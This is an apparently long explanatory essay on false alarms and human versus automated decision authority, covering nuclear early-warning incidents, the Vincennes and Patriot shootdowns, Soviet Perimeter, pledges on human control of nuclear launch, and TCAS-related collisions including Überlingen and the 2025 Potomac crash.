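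A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by continually sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD did not adequately check the outgoing messages for such errors. It kept the same equipment running to find the fault, and the equipment produced another false alarm on 6 June.

The best-known story comes from *From the Shadows* (1996), the memoir of Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning saying that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then a second call putting the number at 2,200. If Gates remembered correctly, Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The hour fits June 1980 better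 than November 1979, the date often given for the story.

On the Soviet side, the sensor itself was wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new network of warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen showed a missile launch from the United States. The computer rated the report as highly reliable, then reported four more launches.

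Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and later gave several reasons. He expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would invite retaliation without preventing it. He knew the satellites were new and thought the system had gone into service too early. The operators who watched the satellite picture directly could not see a missile, and ground radar did not confirm one in the minutes that followed. He admitted that he was not sure, and put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unlucky angle.

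Petrov, whom newspapers often call the man who saved the world, had no missiles to launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a satellite alarm alone would have led to a Soviet launch. But a different report from Petrov would have started a chain of urgent decisions during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he thought some of his colleagues would have passed the alarm on.

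His main argument could also have been wrong, because an enemy who wanted only to kill the Soviet leadership might well have started with a few missiles.

### Why most alarms are false

Petrov had good reason to doubt the alarm, despite the confidence level the computer reported, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one, and an attack comes in one period out of 10,000. A million periods will contain 100 attacks. The detector will catch 99 of them and give 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 periods. So only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, will be right.

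Edwards's rule for odds gives the same answer. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 99 times as likely during an attack as at other times, so one alarm raises the odds to 1 to 101. An alarm from a second detector of the same quality, with unrelated errors, raises them to about even, and an alarm from a third raises them to about 97 to 1. This is why American practice is to seek confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket, and radars, which detect the missile itself.

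In a 1980 report, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 alarms from the real system in the eighteen months to June 1980 that officers assessed as routine, and another 147 in which they had to consider a possible threat. Possible threats therefore came up about every four days, and none was an attack. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that the complacency about such alerts disturbed him. His concern was reasonable, because operators who learn that alarms are nearly always false may be slow to respond to a real attack.

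The calculation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 100, an alarm from the same detector is correct half the time. Officers should then take an alarm more seriously, but a false one is also more dangerous because everyone is more willing to believe it.

The people who assessed the nuclear alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 did well, largely for good reasons. They checked the raw data and noticed patterns that made no military sense. But all of these alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have the same record. The record therefore doesn't show that people are good at this job, which also requires recognizing a real attack. Nobody knows how often the people in these posts would miss one.

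### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

Soviet leaders feared an attack that would kill them before they could give an order, so they had a system built called Perimeter, which went into service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In a crisis the high command would switch Perimeter on. If the system then lost contact with the leadership, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the decision to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below.

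Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version, but by Hoffman's account the Soviet leadership did not build it. He describes a system that keeps people in the loop, though they would have little information beyond the system's output. Other accounts describe a more autonomous system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Automatic retaliation is meant to deter an attacker who hopes a first strike will leave nobody alive to order a reply. In theory, such an attacker has no reason to strike if a system will reply anyway. Yarynich added that leaders who know retaliation is assured can wait when an alarm is ambiguous. Without that assurance, they must choose within minutes between launching and perhaps losing the ability to launch. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a related case for the United States, arguing that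 faster weapons were leaving the president too little time and that the country needed an automated response, perhaps using AI.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter anyone who didn't know about it. That was a flaw in Soviet policy, which a government could fix by announcing the system. False triggers are harder to prevent. Requiring several conditions at once greatly reduces the risk if the conditions fail independently. If each of three independent conditions had a one in 1,000 chance of being falsely met in a crisis, all three would be falsely met in about one in a billion crises. But a single accident, such as a nuclear explosion at a Soviet base, could meet several conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting communications at the same time.

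Missile submarines further weaken the case for automation, because a country with submarines at sea can retaliate after losing its capital, as long as some surviving person can give the order. Yarynich's point about waiting seems right to me only for a system in which people make the final decision and can decline to launch. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, already worked that way. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019, wanted AI almost everywhere in the military except in nuclear command and control.

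### Promises of human control

Governments have since promised to keep people in charge, but their promises cover different parts of the process. The United States, Britain and France have committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States repeated this commitment in October 2025, and in February 2026 a senior defence official said that keeping a human in the loop remained policy. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

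Congress enacted a related provision in December 2024 as section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. It states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, the authentication of orders or the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Its heading includes the term "sense of Congress", which normally means that a provision expresses an opinion and imposes no enforceable duty.

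*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027, would forbid the defense secretary to use autonomy or AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The bill also sets wider rules on autonomous weapons. Members of both parties had sought such a nuclear ban in 2023, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Because the bill defines autonomy to include simple automatic action, the ban would also cover an American version of the Soviet Dead Hand system, even if it contained no AI.

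The prohibition allows exceptions in other statutes, although Liang calls it categorical. A clause in the same section also provides that nothing in the section prevents the lawful use of military capabilities, or the rapid deployment in a crisis or war of capabilities that rely on AI. A nuclear launch would happen in those circumstances. A lawyer could argue that the clause doesn't protect a use the section forbids, because that use wouldn't be lawful, but explicitly exempting the nuclear ban from the clause would be safer.

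None of this was law by 8 December 2026. On 23 July, the Senate's leaders withdrew a motion to take up the committee's bill (BillTrack50, 2026), and by mid-October only the House had passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released what Smith (*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026) called the final text, but both chambers published versions that day and differences remained (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026).

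Even if Congress enacts the committee's wording, it will cover only the last step. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but Liang notes that the committee left this out. The ban doesn't mention warning either. Software could still interpret the satellite data and report to a president that an attack was 99% certain, and the president's decision would comply with the ban. Of these texts, only the American, British and French commitment clearly covers the job Petrov was doing, because it includes the word "informing".

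## Aircraft shot down by mistake in 1988 and 2003

In 1979, NORAD's officers needed about six minutes to confirm with radar and satellite sites that no missiles were coming. Air-defence crews may have less time, and sometimes they have nobody to ask. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes's computers had the airliner's correct altitude, but crew members misreported it. In Iraq, the crews failed to catch a mistake made by the computers.

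### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their types, so the crew had to do that. When the airliner took off, Captain Will Rogers and his crew were fighting Iranian gunboats. About three minutes into the flight, one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks.

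The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Times below are Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance and altitude on the data tapes | What happened on board |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | The crew labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require for anything leaving Iran |
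| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters use |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching; one officer says it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers had planned to fire at this distance but waits |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
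| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner never descended. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder both showed it climbing. Some operators later remembered it descending from about 10:22, but the inquiry concluded that Rogers received correct altitudes until 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

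Accurate information also gave Rogers reason for suspicion. The aircraft had left an airfield used by both airliners and the Iranian air force, and Iran had just moved F-14s there. It was flying straight towards his ship, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. The pilots did not answer repeated radio warnings, perhaps because they did not know the warnings were for them. The inquiry found that such warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft being addressed. The crew had an airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

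### How an airliner became an F-14

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, and the main Aegis computers recorded no other code for it. But at 10:20 the operator in charge of identification saw a Mode II code on a separate device and announced a possible F-14.

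The inquiry's best explanation was that the code came from a military aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device's range setting did not follow the selected aircraft. The operator had to move it by hand, so for almost 90 seconds the device kept picking up replies from around the airfield. Even on the Vincennes, then, the first mistake was partly due to the device's design.

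The label then spread quickly. Many people heard it on the ship's internal voice circuits, and an operator attached "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. Several thought the report had come from the ship's signals-intelligence room, whose staff denied making it. They may have believed that two sources agreed when there was only one. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked contacts, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III response, but he remained convinced it was an F-14. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nothing else changed.

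On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators identified the aircraft as an Iranian airliner, and the captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

The same coordinator on the Vincennes was the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. He repeated them whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. Three others supported him, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. If they had only heard it from him, their agreement added no evidence, as with the four screens in 1979. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at his own console, which showed the altitude. He said he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

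### What the screens left out

The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show live altitude. It appeared only as a number on each operator's console, so anyone who wanted to know whether the aircraft was climbing had to compare successive readings. Rogers seldom used his own read-out because his operators were better at reading them and he was concentrating on the gunboats. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

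Investigators could not reconcile the tapes with what the crew remembered, so they called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their work, the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort what they see to fit that expectation. In another sign of strain, one weapons operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times while the officer who had to approve the request kept pressing the wrong buttons.

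The inquiry also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out the falling distance and his listeners took it for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers himself. I find this at least as plausible, and expectation would have made the mistake harder to notice.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number used by the Sides. A British ship's data link soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, but its actual speed was about 380 knots. The similarity between the remembered speed and the other aircraft's speed could be a coincidence, and the inquiry ruled out a mix-up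 on the data link itself.

### Did the errors decide it?

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the crew's mistaken reports affected the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still unidentified, silent and getting closer.

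Crowe considered the errors one at a time, which is risky because the effects of separate reports multiply under Edwards's rule for combining them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of an attack were 1 to 4 without either report, that the military code multiplied them by 5 and that the descent multiplied them by 4. Either report alone would raise the chance of an attack from 20% to roughly 50%, but both together would raise it to 83%. The reported descent should also have counted for much less than it seemed to, because the people who reported it already believed the aircraft was an F-14.

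The first public account repeated some of the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, but it was inside the corridor. When the inquiry's findings came out, Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said Iran bore heavy responsibility for the loss of the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

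### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

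During the invasion, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On 23 March 2003 a battery's computers classified a returning Tornado as one of these. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to the soldiers who used it.

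The crew could check very little in that time. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The crew could query the aircraft by IFF, but a British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the military IFF mode had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The board also found that batteries had poor links to other radars, and some even to their own battalion headquarters.

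After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the battalion-level officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area.

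In his 2007 report, Hawley described the shootdown of the Navy jet as a case of a misclassified aircraft. His later account, in which the target did not exist, is more detailed and better explains how the interceptor hit the jet.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

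### Trained to trust the system

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against enemy missiles, and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because no attacking missile caused damage or loss of life. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while about 60 batteries were operating, so there were millions of chances for the system to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. Nuclear warning systems have the same problem, since real attacks are rare and even a very low error rate can produce false alarms.

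Hawley found that the Army had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft in several operational tests, but that the information never reached operators' training. The Army expected crews to compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. Crews instead practised routine drills in a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

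Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, had already warned that operators of automated systems lose track of the situation and then lose their skills. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, applied Bainbridge's argument to air defence and added that crew members who seldom need to coordinate become worse at it. They wanted training to cover how reliable a system is and what makes it fail, so that operators would trust it to the right degree.

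The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley's team made similar recommendations in 2004. Before a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, the test unit completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard, and mistaken shootdowns were still far too frequent in the trial. By 2017 Hawley doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system at all. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. His evidence is partly a personal account by someone whose warnings the Army had ignored, but the board reached much the same diagnosis of the automatic operation and the training.

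### More authority for people, or for machines?

Rogers already had final authority over the shot at Flight 655, and Aegis fired when he turned a key, so giving people more authority would not have saved the flight. In Iraq, nobody had decided to shoot at anything, so requiring approval for each target might well have saved the F/A-18. The standby rule was meant to ensure that someone made that decision, but the same order both prepared the system to fire and made it fire.

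The Tornado is a harder case, because a right of veto is of little use to people who have no information besides the computer's. The missile crew had under ten seconds, no second sensor and years of training in trusting the computers, so it would probably have approved the launch.

Giving machines more authority would have made the Patriot problem worse. It might have helped on the Vincennes, depending on the rule for firing. Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and code, so a rule that required a descent or a military code would have spared it, but a rule to shoot any unidentified aircraft that came close and ignored warnings would not. One automatic rule in use that morning marked high-flying contacts as assumed enemies, but only at speeds of at least 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's. The crew had labelled the airliner an assumed enemy under a human order.

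### Checking what the crew said

A third option would have left the decision with Rogers and used the machine to monitor his team. A program would have processed the speech on the voice circuits, picked out statements about an aircraft's altitude or code, and compared them with the computers' data. Nobody has rerun the event with such a program, so any claim about whether it would have helped is an inference. Speech recognition in 1988 was also not good enough for this.

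The best opportunity came at 10:20. A message that the main computers had no military code for this aircraft would have reached the crew more than three minutes before Rogers fired, and before most of them had decided it was an F-14. The message would have removed the main evidence that it was an F-14, but would not have proved the aircraft harmless, since an attacker can switch off its transponder. The second opportunity, when Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending, left 20 to 30 seconds. That is enough time to read "4131 climbing" on a large screen, but perhaps not to hear another voice in a room where people were already shouting.

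The program could also have failed. At least one operator said the aircraft was descending but didn't give its number, so the program might have checked the wrong aircraft. If it had reported small discrepancies, the crew would soon have learned to ignore it. And Rogers might have fired anyway, for the reasons Crowe gave. I still think the program would have improved the airliner's chances, mostly through the earlier warning.

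A check for disagreement between the crew and the computers would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew did not disagree with the computers. A program that compared orders with the system's settings might have saved the F/A-18 by warning the battalion officer that making the launchers ready would fire them.

### The Navy's research on stress

After the inquiry, Crist suggested that the Navy study how stress affects people in the command centres of modern warships. In 1990 the Navy began Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that ran for most of the decade and aimed to improve displays and training.

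One result was a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer directing its weapons. It plotted each aircraft's altitude over time, so that a climb appeared as a rising line, and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins reported in 1996 on a test in which eight expert Navy teams worked through simulated incidents with their usual equipment alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, the teams spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging, but eight teams are far too few to show whether the display would reduce the chance of a rare mistake like that of the Vincennes.

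Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in 1999 that they had taught teams to recognise rising stress and change how they communicated, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. In simulated missions, the trained teams improved and did better than a control group. But sharing information faster is risky if nobody checks it first. On the Vincennes, the mistaken report of an F-14 reached most of the key people within about a minute.

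## Collision warnings in aviation

By 1988, airliners had carried machines that monitored their crews for more than a decade, although nobody had a more complex program that could check what the Vincennes's crew said. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) distinguished two kinds of cockpit automation. A machine can take over a control task, such as holding an altitude, while the pilots monitor it, or it can take over a monitoring task, such as watching for the ground, and monitor the pilots. A designer can automate either kind of task without the other.

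Their main reason for automating the monitoring was that pilots tend to focus on one thing at a time, especially when something unusual happens. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear lamp that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged. A chime sounded as the aircraft left its altitude, and a controller who saw the descent asked an ambiguous question. Neither got the crew's attention, and the aircraft flew into the ground.

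That accident also shows that an alarm can sound without anyone responding. Cockpits already had many alarms, including 455 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 747, and some alarms were false. At Denver in 1976, a warning of an imminent stall went off as an airliner reached take-off speed, although nothing was wrong with the aircraft. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they could not be sure that this was another. They braked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers.

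### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. The United States made it compulsory on airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. It works independently of air traffic control, so that it can still protect an aircraft when a controller makes a mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, which regulates American aviation, explains in a booklet how TCAS II, the version on large airliners, works:

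1. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies give their distance and usually their altitude.
2. From successive replies, TCAS calculates how fast the distance is shrinking and estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest.
3. When that time gets short, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*, the words "Traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act.
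4. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by data link, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

The estimate in step 2 is a simple division:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots have 18 seconds before they meet. At 800 knots, they have 18 seconds when they are four miles apart, so aircraft closing faster get their warning at a greater distance. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude.

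TCAS does not protect against an aircraft without a working transponder, and its instructions work only if pilots follow them. The FAA's safety studies estimated that it would cut near collisions by more than 90%. The remaining near collisions would include some that TCAS itself caused.

### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. One controller was working two positions while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had weakened the centre's own collision warnings and cut its main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call, but could not get through.

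Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. After another seven seconds, TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

The Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot in a rear seat said, "It says climb." The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. *View of the events (last minute)*, an appendix to the official German report, records this exchange. The controller repeated his instruction and the Tupolev kept descending. Controllers in Zurich had no display of TCAS instructions, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before impact, too late to help. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people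 on board.

The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so a crew that relied on him would have stayed level. The table shows the probable outcome of each combination, assuming that a Tupolev crew obeying the controller would have descended as the actual crew did.

| Boeing's crew follows | Tupolev's crew follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | TCAS | Boeing descends, Tupolev climbs, and they separate |
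| Controller | Controller | Boeing stays level, Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| Controller | TCAS | Boeing stays level, Tupolev climbs, and they separate |
| TCAS | Controller | Both descend and collide |

The crews would have avoided the collision if both had followed air traffic control or both had followed TCAS, but the rules didn't make clear which to follow. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) found in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, so its crew could reasonably think they were following the rules.

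The BFU listed two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against their TCAS instruction. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the way Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, staffed its night shift. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide.

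### A near miss in Japan and a new rule

Seventeen months before Überlingen, the same combination had nearly caused a far worse accident. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS then issued a climb instruction to that crew and a descent instruction to the other. The first captain followed the controller and the second followed TCAS, so both jets descended. The jets, with 677 people aboard, missed each other by little more than 100 metres. A last-moment dive injured about 100 people.

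So the danger was known, but the international rules were still ambiguous when the Tupolev took off. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop instructing that aircraft to change its flight path until the conflict is over.

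Crews have good reason to follow TCAS over the controller in those last seconds, because it updates about once a second and coordinates the two aircraft, whereas a controller uses radar that updates more slowly and may talk to only one crew. But TCAS does not detect terrain, which is one reason for the exception. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that ignores an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

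Engineers also changed the program, because some crews may not obey the rule. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes its part in evaluating a 2004 proposal for cases in which one aircraft does not follow its advisory. The resulting version, whose standards were ready in 2008, can reverse its instructions in more situations. For example, if two aircraft are descending together, the crew obeying TCAS may now get an instruction to climb. The same update replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because pilots had occasionally adjusted in the wrong direction.

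### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Airline pilots knew by then that they had to follow a resolution advisory, but the jet's crew never received one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how the controller had told the helicopter's crew about the jet nearly two minutes earlier. The instructor pilot said they had it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, meaning they would keep clear of it by eye. The controller agreed. But it was night, several airliners were approaching, and the helicopter's crew had not heard that this one was circling towards a different runway. The instructor had probably not identified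 the right aircraft.

| Seconds before collision | What happened | Why it did not prevent the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | An app on the helicopter crew's tablets could have shown an alert | The pilots were probably not looking at the tablets, and their helmets did not carry the sound |
| 26 | A conflict alert sounds and flashes at the controller's position | It looks and sounds the same whether a conflict is mild or severe |
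| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter's crew if they can see the jet; TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in the jet | The announcement does not say where the helicopter is |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet | Someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch, which blocks most of the message |
| 15 | The instructor again says they have the aircraft in sight | The controller approves visual separation again |
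| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter and pull up | There is no time left |

TCAS worked as its designers intended. During a descent, it issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet, and the jet was at about 450 feet when the traffic advisory sounded. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and these pilots were busy with a difficult landing. The designers had chosen the height limit partly because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which prevents some of those advisories, but nobody had lowered the limit.

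The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS. With the existing height limit, the only improvement would have been a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. When the investigators allowed resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. This is strong evidence that a lower limit would have helped in this encounter, provided the pilots would have obeyed, which the NTSB thought probable. It is weaker evidence for lowering the limit at every airport, since more advisories near the runway could mean more needless manoeuvres close to the ground. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit was feasible.

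The controller responded to the conflict alert about six seconds after it began. But he checked it by asking the helicopter's crew, whose mistake had created the danger, and they repeated the mistake. Their answer should have counted for little against the alert, which came from radar data and did not depend on what the crew believed. Telling both crews to turn or climb would not have required anyone to see the other aircraft.

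The NTSB put the dangerous helicopter route first in its statement of the cause. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to that runway. Better warnings would have compensated for this danger, and the board counted the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor.

The height limit also hid some of the danger from people who studied the alarms afterwards, because TCAS could not issue resolution advisories in the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the airport triggered 5,328 recorded traffic advisories in airliners but only 78 resolution advisories. The count of traffic advisories is incomplete because about half the airliners using the airport did not record them. Over a similar period, the airport's rate of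 resolution advisories from all causes was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which could have misled an analyst into thinking the airport was safer than average.

### Nuisance alarms and disobedience

A *nuisance alarm* is one that meets the program's criteria but requires no action. Controllers at Reagan often received conflict alerts for aircraft that were already moving apart. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, although some alerts continued across more than one transmission.

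A 2007 study by Kenneth Allendoerfer and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, examined 607 conflict alerts at 22 American air traffic facilities. At facilities that handle traffic around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts. In 67% of the cases where they did act, they had done so before the alert sounded. An estimated 81–87% of the alerts were nuisance alerts.

The study found no operational errors among the alerts that got no response, so these figures don't show that controllers were careless. An alert about a problem the controller has already solved is only a distraction. But real conflicts, like real missile attacks, are rare, and the few useful alerts look and sound just like the rest. The NTSB therefore recommended alerts that vary with the severity of the conflict, so that controllers could keep the mild alerts without having to treat every alert the same way.

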